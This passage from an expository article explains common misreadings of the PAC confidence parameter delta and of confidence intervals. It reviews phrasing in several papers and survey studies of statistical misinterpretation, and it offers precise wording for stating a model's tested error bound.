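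The restatement is partly true. If two models come from the same source and both pass at the same epsilon, there is more evidence for the one that passed the longer test. It is correct to say "the first model passed a stricter test", and more informative to add that a model with a true error above 1% would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it.

### "The sample is 99% representative"

Delta limits the probability of drawing a misleading sample, but this restatement treats it as a measure of how representative the drawn sample is. Whether a sample is misleading depends on the model. In the zero-error test, a sample misleads the developer about a bad model if it contains none of the inputs on which that model errs. The same 459 inputs could reveal one bad model's errors and miss another's, so they have no single degree of representativeness for delta to measure.

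The correct restatement is "if the model's true error is above 1%, fewer than 1% of 459-input samples would contain none of its errors".

*Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024), which uses PAC theory to estimate how many random tests a piece of software needs, similarly describes 1 − delta as "the confidence that we are inferring from a representative distribution". Read alone, this suggests that delta concerns whether the data came from the right distribution, which the theory assumes. But the sentences just before it explain that a random sample may be unrepresentative and that delta bounds this risk. The passage as a whole correctly attributes the randomness to the sample, so "distribution" is probably a slip for "sample".

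### Wording in other papers

Some descriptions of delta are much more precise. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) studies an algorithm that learns which strings of symbols belong to a formal language. It says that the outer probability is over the samples drawn "and the internal randomness of the learning algorithm", and separately that the inner probability is over strings, so a reader can tell what would vary if someone repeated the procedure. The paper's informal summary is slightly looser. It says that delta quantifies how "high" the probability of a good result is, but that probability is at least 1 − delta.

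*Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018), a thesis, says that delta "indicates how likely the classifier" is to meet the accuracy requirement. A reader who saw only this phrase might apply it to one trained classifier or think that a larger delta is better. But two sentences earlier, the thesis correctly says that the hypothesis an algorithm returns after seeing the data has error at most epsilon with probability at least 1 − delta. The later phrase is acceptable as a loose reminder of that definition.

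Some loose phrases are wrong even in context. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) correctly attributes the randomness to the choice of training set, but it defines an approximately correct model as one that makes "a training error of no more than" epsilon. Training error is the error on the sample, which the learner can see. A learner that memorises its examples has zero training error however badly it does on new inputs, so a guarantee about training error would be worthless. The formula that follows correctly uses the true error, measured relative to the best model in the class, so only the wording is wrong.

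### Surveys of confidence intervals

The best-known evidence that people misread confidence statements comes from Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. They surveyed 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities. Participants read that a professor had reported a 95% confidence interval for a mean, running from 0.1 to 0.4. They then marked six statements as true or false. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false, and the instructions said that all, several or none might be correct. After the removal of two researchers with unusable answers, the shares who accepted each statement were:

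| Statement, in brief | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is above 0 with probability at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The mean equals 0 with probability below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the mean equals 0 is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with probability 95% | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| We can be 95% confident that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
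| In 95% of repeated experiments, the true mean falls between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |

First-year students accepted 3.51 statements on average, master's students 3.24 and researchers 3.45. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six, and participants who rated themselves as more experienced in statistics did no better.

Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would accept three statements on average. The first-year students had not yet studied statistical inference, so many of them may have been guessing. The averages are therefore better evidence that researchers lacked reliable knowledge than that they shared a particular misreading. Still, 59% of researchers accepted the statement that the observed interval has a 95% probability of containing the mean. This is the same mistake as saying that the certified model has a 99% probability of meeting its error limit.

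### The dispute over the survey

Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, objected that some of the statements are correct under other common meanings of "probability". In a passage that Morey and colleagues quote, they treat "95% confident" as shorthand for saying that a statement was randomly selected from statements that are 95% accurate overall, and that "we have no other basis on which to judge" its accuracy.

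Morey and colleagues, the four researchers who ran the survey, replied that we often have another basis, because of relevant subsets and the reference class problem. They also checked whether participants had answered as someone with Miller and Ulrich's reading should, by accepting the first five statements and rejecting the last, which wrongly implies that the true mean changes from one experiment to the next. Only seven of the 151 participants they classed as non-students did so.

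The answers were also inconsistent with each other. If the mean has a 95% probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4, it must have at least a 95% probability of being above zero. Yet only 51% of the non-students who accepted the first claim accepted the second. No alternative meaning of "probability" easily explains this, as long as each participant used the same meaning throughout.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, criticised the survey's design. All six statements counted as false, so any general willingness to answer "true" looked like misinterpretation. Participants who didn't know an answer also had to guess. They repeated the survey in Spanish with 313 first-year and 158 master's students in Madrid, adding two statements they considered correct. Afterwards, they asked the master's students which questions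 they would rather have skipped. Of the 144 who answered, 18 marked every question and only 15 marked none.

The first-year students accepted the original and the added statements at about the same rate, which supports the suspicion that they were guessing. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found that the master's students were more inclined to accept the added statements, and concluded that their education had been fairly effective. But this evidence is weak, because even with the unwanted answers removed, acceptance rates for individual statements did not differ noticeably between the two added statements and the original six. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana suggest that knowledgeable students gave the original statements a correct reading, but true/false answers cannot confirm this.

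One of the added statements, that someone who claims the mean lies in the observed interval has a 95% chance of being right, is disputed. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana defend it by comparing the claim to a ball drawn from an urn in which 95% of the balls are red, except that nobody sees the colour. Lytsy and colleagues object that the statement assigns a probability to a fixed quantity after the interval is known, which conventional confidence interval theory doesn't support.

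### What the wider evidence supports

Lytsy and colleagues' systematic review covers 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians. About 12 of the studies, with over 5,700 participants, dealt with confidence intervals. The studies varied too much to combine their results, but they consistently found that participants had difficulties, and more senior participants didn't reliably do better. In US studies of medical residents and nursing faculty, about 12% to 46% of answers to questions on confidence intervals were correct.

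Some of the more dramatic figures are hard to interpret. In two Chinese studies that used the six statements, about 90% or more of participants accepted at least one, but someone guessing at random would do so 98% of the time. The review also criticises studies with faulty answer keys. In one, the option marked as most correct was that there is a "95% likelihood" that the true value lies in the observed interval.

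None of the 55 studies asked about PAC guarantees, so applying their results to delta is an inference. The inference is reasonable for the zero-error test, because a clean result gives a one-sided confidence interval as well as a PAC guarantee, and developers describe both with the word "confident". But people who work with PAC bounds may have more mathematical training than the psychologists and clinicians in these studies. They can also mistake epsilon for delta, an error that isn't possible with a confidence interval for a mean because it has no second probability.

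### Acceptable shorthand

Some short phrases are accurate. "The test has a 99% confidence level" is fine because it describes the test. "We reject a true error above 1% at the 99% level" is also fine for readers who know what rejecting a hypothesis means. It means that a model with a higher error would have been very unlikely to produce this result, but it doesn't give the probability that the model's error is that high.

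"We are 99% confident that the true error is at most 1%" is acceptable if the document explains that 99% is the test's confidence level and the developer has no information that sets this case apart, such as a high base rate of bad models or a recognisable defect in the sample. Miller and Ulrich include the second condition in their reading of "95% confident", which specifies that there is no other basis for judgement.

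Even under those conditions, Morey and colleagues would avoid the phrase. They point out that a statistics textbook by Morris DeGroot once used similar wording for an observed interval, but the current edition has dropped it and warns that such an interpretation isn't safe in general. A technical report can define the term for its readers, but most readers of a press release or sales brochure will probably take "99% confident" as a probability about the product.

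When delta is one in a billion, a developer who accepts Cournot's principle may leave out the confidence level and say that the true error is at most 1%. She should still say how she checked the sampling, because delta doesn't cover flaws in it.

### A complete statement

A developer who has room for a full sentence could write:

> We tested the model on 459 requests drawn independently and at random from January's traffic. We had not used any of these requests to build or choose the model. If its true error on that traffic were above 1% (epsilon), the model would have passed on fewer than 1% (delta) of such samples.

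This wording shows that delta is a share of the samples she could have drawn, and that epsilon is an error rate on January's traffic. It also includes the assumptions that the requests were independent and fresh. Anyone who wants to use the model in June has to decide whether June's traffic will be similar to January's.

She should add that she fixed the passing rule in advance, and say how many candidates she tested and how many passed.

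For a model that an algorithm learned from the sample, the wording has to change, because a different sample could have produced a different model. With the class of 2^20 models from the finite-class calculation, she could write:

> If some model in our class makes no errors on this data distribution, our algorithm produces a model with a true error of at most 1% from at least 99% of random training samples of 1,847 independent examples. We trained this model on one random sample of this size.
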